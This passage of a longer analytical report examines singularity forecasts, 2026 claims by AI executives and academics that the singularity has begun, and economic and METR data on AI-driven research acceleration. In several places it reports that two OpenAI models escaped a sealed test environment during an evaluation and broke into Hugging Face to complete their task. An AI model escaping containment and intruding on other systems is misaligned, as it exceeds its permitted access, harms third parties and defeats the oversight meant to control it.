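Some of those who predict the singularity have also tried to bring it about. In 1991 "singularitarian" meant someone who believed in the concept, but it came to mean someone who works to make the singularity happen and go well. Yudkowsky wrote a statement of the movement's principles in 2000 and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but within eight months he began to worry that it would not automatically be kind, and he turned to making it safe. In 2009, Singularity University opened at a NASA research centre in California to prepare future leaders for accelerating change.

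Critics have often called the movement a religion. The science journalist John Horgan did so in 2008, borrowing the novelist Ken MacLeod's description of the singularity as "the rapture for nerds". Kurzweil replies that his forecasts come from data on computing. Gordon Moore, whose law describes much of that data, nevertheless thought the singularity would never happen.

Academic researchers on long-run change study many of the same curves without promoting the singularity. They include Modis, who publishes mainly in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, and Korotayev, who works in big history, a field that places human history within the history of the universe. Kurzweil, who does promote the singularity, used Modis's data. In a 2020 volume that Korotayev co-edited, the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil of drawing conclusions that his models couldn't support.

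Academic researchers have made poor forecasts despite their caution. Fisher and Severini recall that Modis fitted an S-curve to early Internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Forecasters who assume that growth will level off have to guess where, because it is hard to tell from the early part of the curve.

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue more broadly that singularity forecasts make a contestable philosophy of history look like technical knowledge. Vinge, for example, wrote in 1983 that the process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted but was "not important", because the outcome was certain. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, distances himself from the movement, but in Fisher and Severini's reading he still treats technology as a force with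 a fate of its own.

Such certainty can help fulfil the prediction. If companies and governments believe that someone will build superhuman AI, each has a reason to build it first. Vinge described this motive in 1993. Fisher and Severini think if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They would like historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate, and partly blame those disciplines for having ignored it.

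This is a strong objection to claims that the singularity is destined to happen. It is weaker against someone who gives a 20% chance and explains why, and Fisher and Severini accept that this more modest argument may be right. Their point about competition makes it slightly more plausible, since a race to build AI brings in the money and people that faster progress requires.

### Dates past and pending

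Fisher and Severini trace the practice of predicting a date for the singularity to the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal production to a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that the progress of thought would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
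| Adams, 1909 | Infinitely fast progress | By 2025 | Failed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Infinite population | 13 November 2026 | Failed: about 8.3 billion people |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | The computing power of a human brain for $1,000 | By 2030 | Came early, on Moravec's estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Disputable |
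| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence itself | 2005–2030 | Pending |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots that reason as well as people | By about 2040 | Pending |
| Hanson, 2000 | An economy that doubles within weeks | Ten dates from 1963 to 2162 | Three had passed before publication; the rest start in 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Pending |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Pending |

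Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most successful of these predictions. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a computer would need to perform about 10 trillion operations a second to match a human brain. A graphics card that cost $700 passed that speed in 2017, 13 years earlier than he predicted, but this did not produce a machine as intelligent as a person. Kurzweil's estimate is 2,000 times as high as Moravec's, so nobody can say with confidence when hardware reached the human level. Forecasts of computing power have done well because they extend a measured trend, whereas forecasting intelligence also requires assuming what that power will achieve.

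Vinge's prediction is the hardest to judge. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. No machine had surpassed human intelligence in general by 2023, when the thirty years ended, but the means to create one might have existed unused. The 2030 date is a better test because it applies to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, not just the means to create it.

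Any singularity forecast whose date has passed must have failed, because if one had come true, people would not still be debating when the singularity will come. These failures count against the methods behind the forecasts, but they don't show that the singularity is impossible, just as early failures to fly didn't show that aeroplanes were impossible.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, for instance, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. They also tested a common joke, that people predict AI will arrive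 just in time to save them from death, and found no evidence for it.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in 2016 that this resulted from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering of predictions around 20 years ahead does not depend on that column. Forecasters may favor 20 years because it is near enough to be interesting but too far away for them to be proved wrong soon.

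Wide agreement on a forecast of human-level AI in about 20 years is therefore little reason to believe it. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2050 and 2047 are 24 and 21 years after the survey, so they closely fit the old pattern. However, if forecasters always placed human-level AI 20 years ahead, their dates would keep moving later. Müller and Bostrom's respondents already gave dates between 2040 and 2050 in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts' respondents gave a date 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. The definitions in these surveys differ, but the expected date does not seem to be moving later as it did for earlier generations.

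Armstrong and Sotala also stressed that people who predict AI get almost no feedback to learn from. This has changed for short-term forecasts, since anyone who predicts an AI's test score can now find out within a year whether they were right. The boldest dates are also too close to fit the old pattern. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, while Vinge's outer limit and the median date in the AI Futures Project's survey are both 2030.

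## The claims that the singularity has already begun

Some people who build AI have stopped predicting a date for the singularity because they think it has already begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his rival Elon Musk both said so in July 2026. A few academics with no AI company to promote agreed, but several scientists disagreed. Much of the dispute is about what "singularity" means, and hardly any of those who say it has begun have defined it.

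### Altman's changing position

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog essay, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can turn back. He supported his claim with more modest evidence, that researchers were using AI to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he said it differed from an AI updating its own code with no human help. He expected other feedback loops to strengthen this process, as income from AI paid for more data centres and robots learned to build more robots.

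In the essay, Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that people soon take each new wonder for granted. He expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, but also thought the decade would probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took the event horizon to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated argument on social media about whether AI had reached it. Altman's forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights" has held up well. By August of that year, OpenAI said that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science.

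On 25 July 2026, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss the singularity over lunch "in a very not-serious way", and said he expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The models had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get what they needed to complete the test. Many commentators therefore judged Altman's remark in light of the break-in.

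Altman's seven-word remark did not define the singularity, so journalists supplied four different definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined it as the point at which AI can improve itself. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described it as AI surpassing humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defined it as the threshold beyond which people can't predict how the technology will advance. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defined it as AI becoming better than people at generating results, and reported that an expert at the Technion, an Israeli university, thought Altman might be right.

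In an interview released on 6 December by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Altman again described the singularity as still to come, saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself. A week earlier, he and his colleague Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had reached this conclusion with regret. He said his confidence was "not super-high" that nothing would go wrong for people if someone started full recursive self-improvement.

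### Are the statements consistent?

Taken literally, the claims contradict each other, since nobody can be in the singularity in July and on the eve of it in December. The first and last statements fit together better, because a traveller who has crossed a black hole's event horizon has not yet reached the singularity at its centre but can no longer avoid it. Altman's proposal for limits does not fit this metaphor, however, because it assumes that companies and governments can still choose to stop.

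More charitably, he may be using "singularity" for two things. In July he may have meant the long, gradual process described in his essay. In 2025 he had predicted that AI would surpass people in every field by 2030, so he was probably not claiming that it had already done so. In December he seems to have meant a later stage, close to Vinge's definition, when people can no longer follow what AI does. He wanted limits so that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future", which implies that they still can, so "on the eve" is a reasonable description by that definition.

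Altman does not keep to this meaning in the December interview, however. He also asked how people were supposed to "live through the singularity" now that AI makes discoveries at such a rate, as though the singularity had already started. In an edited Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he considers history no longer a reliable guide. His account of the facts has barely changed since 2025. He still says that AI helps to improve AI but does not yet run the process. His view of the danger changed more between July and December. In July he called rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them, and by December he was asking for a limit himself.

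Altman has not claimed that a third turning point in growth has begun. He said in December that gross domestic product "may go down" while life gets better. 凤凰网 reports that the coming change was also compared in the conversation to a new Renaissance rather than to the industrial revolution. The Renaissance, unlike the industrial revolution, was not a turning point in growth.

### Musk and other technology leaders

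Musk has been saying since January 2026 that the singularity has arrived, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In late July, shortly before Altman's interview came out, he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post listing recent AI achievements. According to 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, a Chinese report on both men's remarks, the list included the Hugging Face break-in, counterexamples to two famous mathematical conjectures, progress on a third problem and a large set of software flaws found by Anthropic's AI.

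Axios quotes a fuller version from around the end of July: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." This is the closest Musk comes to a definition, and it sets a low standard, since calculators have long been superhuman at arithmetic and chess programs at chess. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the chief executives has defined the term. Marcus also traces similar remarks by Musk back to 2017. If he is right, Musk's posts are little help in dating anything that happened in 2026.

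*Welcome to April 27, 2026* (2026), an issue of the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross's newsletter The Innermost Loop, treats it as settled that the singularity has begun. It opens: "The Singularity is the weather now, not the forecast." The same issue reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was most surprised by how long the period of roughly human-level AI had lasted, which he put at three to five years so far. This fits less well with the claim, because that period should be short in an intelligence explosion of the kind Good imagined.

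Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful. In May 2026 he placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", which suggests that we are approaching the singularity but have not reached it. He also predicted that AI would bring a change 100 times as great as the industrial revolution, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). Of the leaders' statements, his comes closest to predicting a third turning point, though he was describing a future change.

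Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". An exponential has no natural starting point, so the phrase does not imply a start date. Anthropic also claims that its model Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Outsiders can check that claim much more easily than a claim that the singularity has begun.

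All these executives run companies that gain when investors believe AI is about to transform the world. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke in July, and one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in Faster Please, a newsletter that favours faster economic growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". But commercial interest does not fully explain what executives say. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on, yet he has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The executives' interests are a good reason to distrust their choice of words, but not a mathematical proof that anyone can check.

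### Academics who think it has begun

In September 2026, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that the singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher himself, but no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. His claim is more persuasive because he once argued the opposite. In a 2009 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that superhuman AI might be a thousand years away, or several thousand. He later worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years.

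Aaronson asks whether, if someone had sent the news of the past few weeks back twenty years, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. He thinks he would have, and that people should not change the standard now that AI has met it. By then AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and AI agents had escaped from their test environments, two of the warning signs that 虎嗅网's *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026) describes him as checking off.

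The test helps keep people from raising the standard after it has been met, but it measures only whether events resemble what people once imagined. To a reader in 1949, news of the 1969 Moon landing would have looked like the beginning of settlement in space, which did not follow. A reader in 2006 would also have expected the rest of the singularity to come soon after the first signs, and the test can't show whether it will.

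Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, makes the claim only for pure mathematics research. In *The Singularity*, Woit (2026) judges that this "very narrow field" has now reached it. He wrote on 8 December, less than three weeks after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis and days after OpenAI disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture. The night before, an announcement had covered a long list of major problems in number theory. He found it hard to imagine what the field would look like afterwards, so he thinks it meets Vinge's condition.

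In his description, most of the new mathematics arrives as huge files that people can't read, written in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Nearly everyone has to wait for those with the best AI agents to make it readable. 虎嗅网 calls this an "understanding deficit" and reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have warned that people are losing the ability to understand proofs. Progress in proving theorems can therefore be much faster than progress in using them. Mathematics is also a very small part of the economy, so AI could take over all of it without a visible effect on world product.

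*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) makes a broader case from six days in November. Besides the Riemann proof, Bauschard lists rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, which Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart, and a proposal about quantum gravity that a Stanford physicist developed with AI over several months. He also cites a historian who used AI to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. These examples show that AI is useful beyond mathematics, but results from one week are weak evidence of a lasting change in the rate of discovery.

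### Those who say it has not begun

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject Altman's claim in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They read Vinge as requiring machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. Today's language models do not change while they run, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a model more intelligent takes another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and people to start it.

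Riemer and Peter are correct about fixed models, but the point proves less than they suggest. In Good's argument, a machine designs a better machine and never has to alter itself, so a model that wrote the code and prepared the data for its successor would be enough. Their claim that people still start every round of improvement is stronger. Axios agreed in August that people were choosing the research goals, checking the results and running the computing infrastructure, and that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement.

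They also argue that it is meaningless to say AI could "surpass" human intelligence, because human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs and can't be ranked on the same scale as a machine's. If they are right, AI can never surpass human intelligence in general, whatever it achieves. But this is an objection to the definition, and it leaves open the narrower question that matters for growth, which is whether machines will do most human work better than people.

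Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be one part of the singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, which "didn't happen at all" in the Hugging Face case. The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blames the break-in on careless security. He told Live Science that engineers build secure test environments all the time, and that he had helped design one for confidential data in Britain's health service. Both men make a good case that the break-in is poor evidence of a singularity, but their arguments don't address the evidence from research.

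Crowcroft concedes more about research, where he thinks that the point at which most improvements to AI come from AI writing and optimising its own code is "slowly arriving". He considers this unremarkable, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age and have used compilers to write software for decades. For growth economists, the important difference is that software that could replace a researcher would increase the number of toolmakers, which those earlier tools did not do.

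Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight. Anyone on an exponential curve sees a steep slope ahead and a flat one behind, wherever they stand, so feeling that a critical point has arrived is not evidence that it has. Altman's essay uses the same curve to explain why the singularity feels so ordinary to people living through it. Seth's argument is sounder, because the curve would look just as steep to someone living decades before the singularity. He also thinks AI in the singularity would have to "be good at everything and change everything", not just excel at many things.

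Marcus would look for more than AI that can do whatever an expert can. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage devised ten tasks that AI should do as well as the best people before anyone calls it generally intelligent. The tasks include writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Marcus also points out that people can still switch AI off, and that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with it have quietly rehired them. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as ruling out a singularity this decade.

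Most of these replies date from July and August 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem or helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Objections about what AI cannot do have therefore become outdated faster than objections about what "singularity" means. The proofs are a strong candidate for Marcus's third example, but they don't address his point about screenplays.

Bostrom's position is between the two camps. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks AI still lacks the ability to keep learning. He says working with it is like having a brilliant new recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the event horizon without noticing. The technology executive Robert Szczerba thinks Altman's gentler kind of singularity may be under way, but sees no evidence of a runaway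 cycle beyond human control.

In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) found two South African experts who agreed on the test for Altman's claim but reached different verdicts. Such agreement is unusual in this debate, where people who accept the claim and people who reject it often apply different standards to the same facts. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman's gradual version is especially hard to refute because every new ability can count as another sign that the transformation has begun.

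### A singularity in the past

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 2010 blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. By his account, technology had grown in ways that not even geniuses could forecast, and human life had changed almost beyond recognition. He offered markets and bureaucracies as examples of the vast inhuman intelligences of science fiction, since they process information on a scale no person can grasp and operate without regard for people.

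Shalizi's argument works well for two of the meanings of "singularity", because industry greatly raised the growth rate and few people in 1700 could have imagined the world of 1918. It works less well for machine intelligence, since markets and bureaucracies are made of people and cannot be copied like software. His end date of 1918 is also doubtful, because world product grew fastest in the 1960s. A past singularity is not evidence against a future one, since Hanson also calls industry a singularity and still expects another.

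The economist Wim Naudé also locates the decisive break in the past, but expects a grimmer sequel. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that the industrial revolution began the last phase of human existence. He starts from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter devised to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's history. Suppose that a civilization must first pass through *k* steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then proportional to

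t^k

With six steps, a planet that produces a civilization has a 1-in-64 chance of doing so in the first half of its habitable period and about a 74% chance of doing so in the last fifth.

Naudé applies the model to industry, which appeared only after modern humans had existed for some 300,000 years. His steps include a large population, accumulated knowledge and a shift towards smaller, better-educated families. He dates the change to about 1700, the point from which estimates of world product best fit a power law, a type of statistical distribution. In his account, growth took off once the steps were complete, much as a cancer does once a cell has acquired enough mutations. He expects growth to continue until it puts a lethal burden on the planet.

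Naudé estimates that limits on energy will stop growth in less than 400 years, or about 26 to 30 years after the invention of an artificial superintelligence if one causes explosive growth. The size of that reduction is plausible, because an economy that doubles every 35 years doubles about 11 times in 400 years, and at Davidson's threshold of 30% a year 11 doublings would take about 30 years. In Naudé's view, AI would therefore bring the end of the present era of growth closer rather than open a new one.

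The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with Carter's steps. In Carter's model, each step has a small, fixed chance of happening in any year, whereas in Kremer's model of population and ideas, each advance makes the next more likely. If Kremer's model is right, the rise of industry was not an unlikely event, and its late arrival needs no special explanation. The limits on energy do not depend on the comparison, but they would also apply to an economy that had not gone through six hard steps.

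### What would have to be true now

Each definition of the singularity has a looser and a stricter version, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing the looser version of one definition with the stricter version of another. For both versions of each definition, the table lists what would have to be true today for the singularity to have begun.

| Definition | "It has begun" in the modest sense if | "It has begun" in the full sense if | Positions taken in 2025 and 2026 |
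|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to its own improvement | AI does part of the work of developing better AI | AI develops one better successor after another with little human help, and the gains do not die away | Altman, Bostrom and Crowcroft accept early or partial forms; Altman and Axios treat full self-improvement as still to come |
| AI surpasses people | AI outdoes leading experts in some fields | AI outdoes the best people at every mental task | Musk claims the modest sense, and Woit and Aaronson see it in mathematics; Seth and Marcus require something close to the full sense |
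| Loss of predictability | Experts in at least one field can't say what it will look like in a few years | Nobody can usefully forecast technology or society, because minds beyond human understanding drive the changes | Woit reports the modest sense in mathematics; Altman's call for limits implies that the full sense is still avoidable |
| A jump in the growth rate | World product grows well above its recent rate of about 3% a year, and the increase lasts | World product doubles every few months, a jump like the one from farming to industry | Hassabis predicts a change greater than the industrial revolution; none of the executives quoted above says that growth has already jumped |

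## What economic data and AI research data show in 2026

Of the four definitions of the singularity, a jump in the growth rate is the easiest to check, because statistical offices measure output every quarter. They had recorded no such jump by late 2026. In AI research, however, outside evaluators who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping to build them.

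### Growth in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. AI investment and consumer spending both contributed to the rise. Building a data centre adds to gross domestic product (GDP) whether or not the AI inside later makes anyone more productive.

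Output per hour of work is a better guide to technology, because it does not rise merely when more people have jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, during which AI improved greatly.

| | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
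|---|---|---|
| American output per hour, to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| World product, recent years | about 3% | 23 years |
| American GDP, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| A jump like the one from farming to industry | about 1,500% | 3 months |

American growth would have to rise sevenfold to reach Davidson's threshold, and world growth tenfold. The 4.3% rate is not unusual, since the American economy grew faster than that over whole years in the mid-1960s and in 1984.

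The division of income has changed more noticeably. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income earned in the American economy in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees' share is below half.

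### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In a model by William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics at Yale, a fall in workers' share of income is one of the signs that should appear before cheap computing causes explosive growth. Nordhaus checked American data for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which first circulated in 2015.

In the model, output comes from labour (*L*) and capital (*K*), which includes computers. The outcome depends on σ, which here measures how easily capital can replace labour. The ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share changes in proportion to

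(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is above 1, capital's share rises as machines accumulate. Growth then depends increasingly on machines, which the economy can produce, and less on the slowly growing number of workers. As computers get cheaper, the same savings buy more of them each year, and growth speeds up without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and additional machines reduce capital's share, because labour limits output.

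Even with σ above 1, the change can be slow. Suppose capital receives a third of income and labour two thirds. Capital per worker then has to rise fourfold before the shares are equal if σ is 2, and 32-fold if σ is 1.25.

Five of Nordhaus's seven tests came out negative. In the two positive tests, capital's share of income was rising and computers and software made up a growing part of all capital, but both were changing so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away. The table applies four of the tests to 2026.

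| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | American data for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Negative |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Negative | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive but slow | Probably positive, since the pay share is at a record low |
| Computing makes up more of all capital | Positive but slow | Probably positive, given the spending on AI |

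Pay per hour is roughly output per hour multiplied by the share of output that goes to pay, so if output per hour rises by 2.1% while that share falls, pay per hour must rise by less than 2.1%. In Nordhaus's model, wage growth instead speeds up as a singularity approaches, because each worker has more and more machines to work with.

The record low in the pay share is weaker evidence than it looks. The income that does not go to employees includes self-employed earnings and taxes on production as well as returns to capital. Weak competition between companies can also raise profits without any machine replacing a worker. Even if the pay share fell by one percentage point every year, it would take about 50 years to reach zero.

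Nordhaus's tests assume that machines will keep replacing labour about as easily as they have in the past. AI that could do most jobs would raise σ, the measure of this ease, possibly within a few years. The tests are therefore better at detecting a gradual approach to explosive growth than a sudden one.

### Could GDP miss the change?

Altman's remark that GDP "may go down" while life gets better suggests that these figures could be measuring the wrong thing. He is right that technological progress can reduce how much people spend, but growth statistics normally refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes.

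Suppose people spend $50 on food and $50 on legal advice. AI then cuts the price of advice by 90%, and people use three times as much of it. They now spend $15 on advice and still $50 on food, so total spending falls from $100 to $65. But at the old prices, their new purchases would cost $200, twice the original total. At the new prices, their old purchases would cost $55, so the increase to $65 is 18%. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two comparisons, so they would report that real GDP had risen by 54%.

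Real GDP can still miss a great deal. If someone stops paying a tutor and uses a free AI instead, the tutor's fee disappears from GDP and little replaces it. Statisticians also struggle to measure improvements in quality. In a 1996 study of lighting, Nordhaus compared the price of light itself with the official price of lamps and fuel. He found that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of about a thousand over two centuries, or 3.6% a year.

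Economists mainly answer that such errors are too small to hide a third turning point. Lighting is an extreme case. De Long's much broader adjustment for new goods multiplied the growth in output per head since 1800 by four, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year. For the world economy to be growing by 30% a year when official figures show 3%, statisticians would have to be missing 27 percentage points a year. The error would also have to be new, because correcting a long-standing error of similar size would raise past growth as much as present growth.

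The economist Chad Syverson tested a milder version of this argument in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Some had argued that American productivity growth only seemed to slow after 2004 because statistics missed the benefits of free digital services. Syverson found that the slowdown had cost about $3 trillion a year in output by 2015, far more than estimates of those unmeasured benefits. Free AI services could be worth much more than free search and social media, but they would have to be worth many times more to change the conclusion about growth.

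If Altman were right and real GDP fell while life improved, the change would be enormous but different from the two earlier turning points. It would be nearly the opposite of farming, which multiplied world product while leaving the average person close to subsistence.

### How much calm figures prove

World economic growth in 2026 is ordinary, which rules out the claim that the economy is already in a much faster growth mode. The growth figures are much weaker evidence about the next few years, because in Hanson's simulated transition, growth still looks normal about a year before it takes off. People who expect a turning point in 2030 would have predicted the same figures for 2026 as people who expect none.

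If Hanson is right, a new growth mode should already be growing at its own rate on a small scale, and the AI companies are the obvious candidate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that revenue from the most advanced AI grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Over a full year that would be $68 billion, equivalent to about 0.2% of American GDP.

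A sector that size could sharply raise total growth with very little warning. If it grew eightfold each year and the rest of the economy did not grow, the whole economy would grow by 1.4% in the first year, about 11% in the second and about 80% in the third.

A sector can keep growing this fast only if its sales make up a rapidly increasing share of the economy's output. Revenue also overstates what AI adds, because much of it pays for chips and electricity that other industries make, and some customers spend less elsewhere to afford it. Many young industries have grown this fast from a small base and then slowed down. The growth in AI revenue is therefore consistent with both the start of a new growth mode and the early years of an ordinary successful technology. The difference is whether AI can speed up its own improvement, and evidence of that has to come from inside the AI companies.

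### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR had unusual access to one of these companies, Anthropic, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

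The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That figure depends on how one analyses the data, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Allowing for such problems, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

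Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's newest internal models. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then continued at its former rate, which would be a change in level, like a one-off rise in output. The internal models make that explanation less convincing.

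AI progress had sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight types of curve on four measures of AI ability. Three measures showed a clear acceleration around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that the other three focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

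The speed-up at Anthropic comes on top of this earlier one, because METR's comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the newer speed-up. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

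The 80% figure is the most important number for an intelligence explosion and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that the removed material included most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. METR took no payment, but readers cannot see this evidence and have to rely on METR's reputation for independence.

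According to the same account, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". This fits only the modest version of recursive self-improvement.

### What Anthropic told its investors

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents for Anthropic's sale of shares. In the first, dated 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold.

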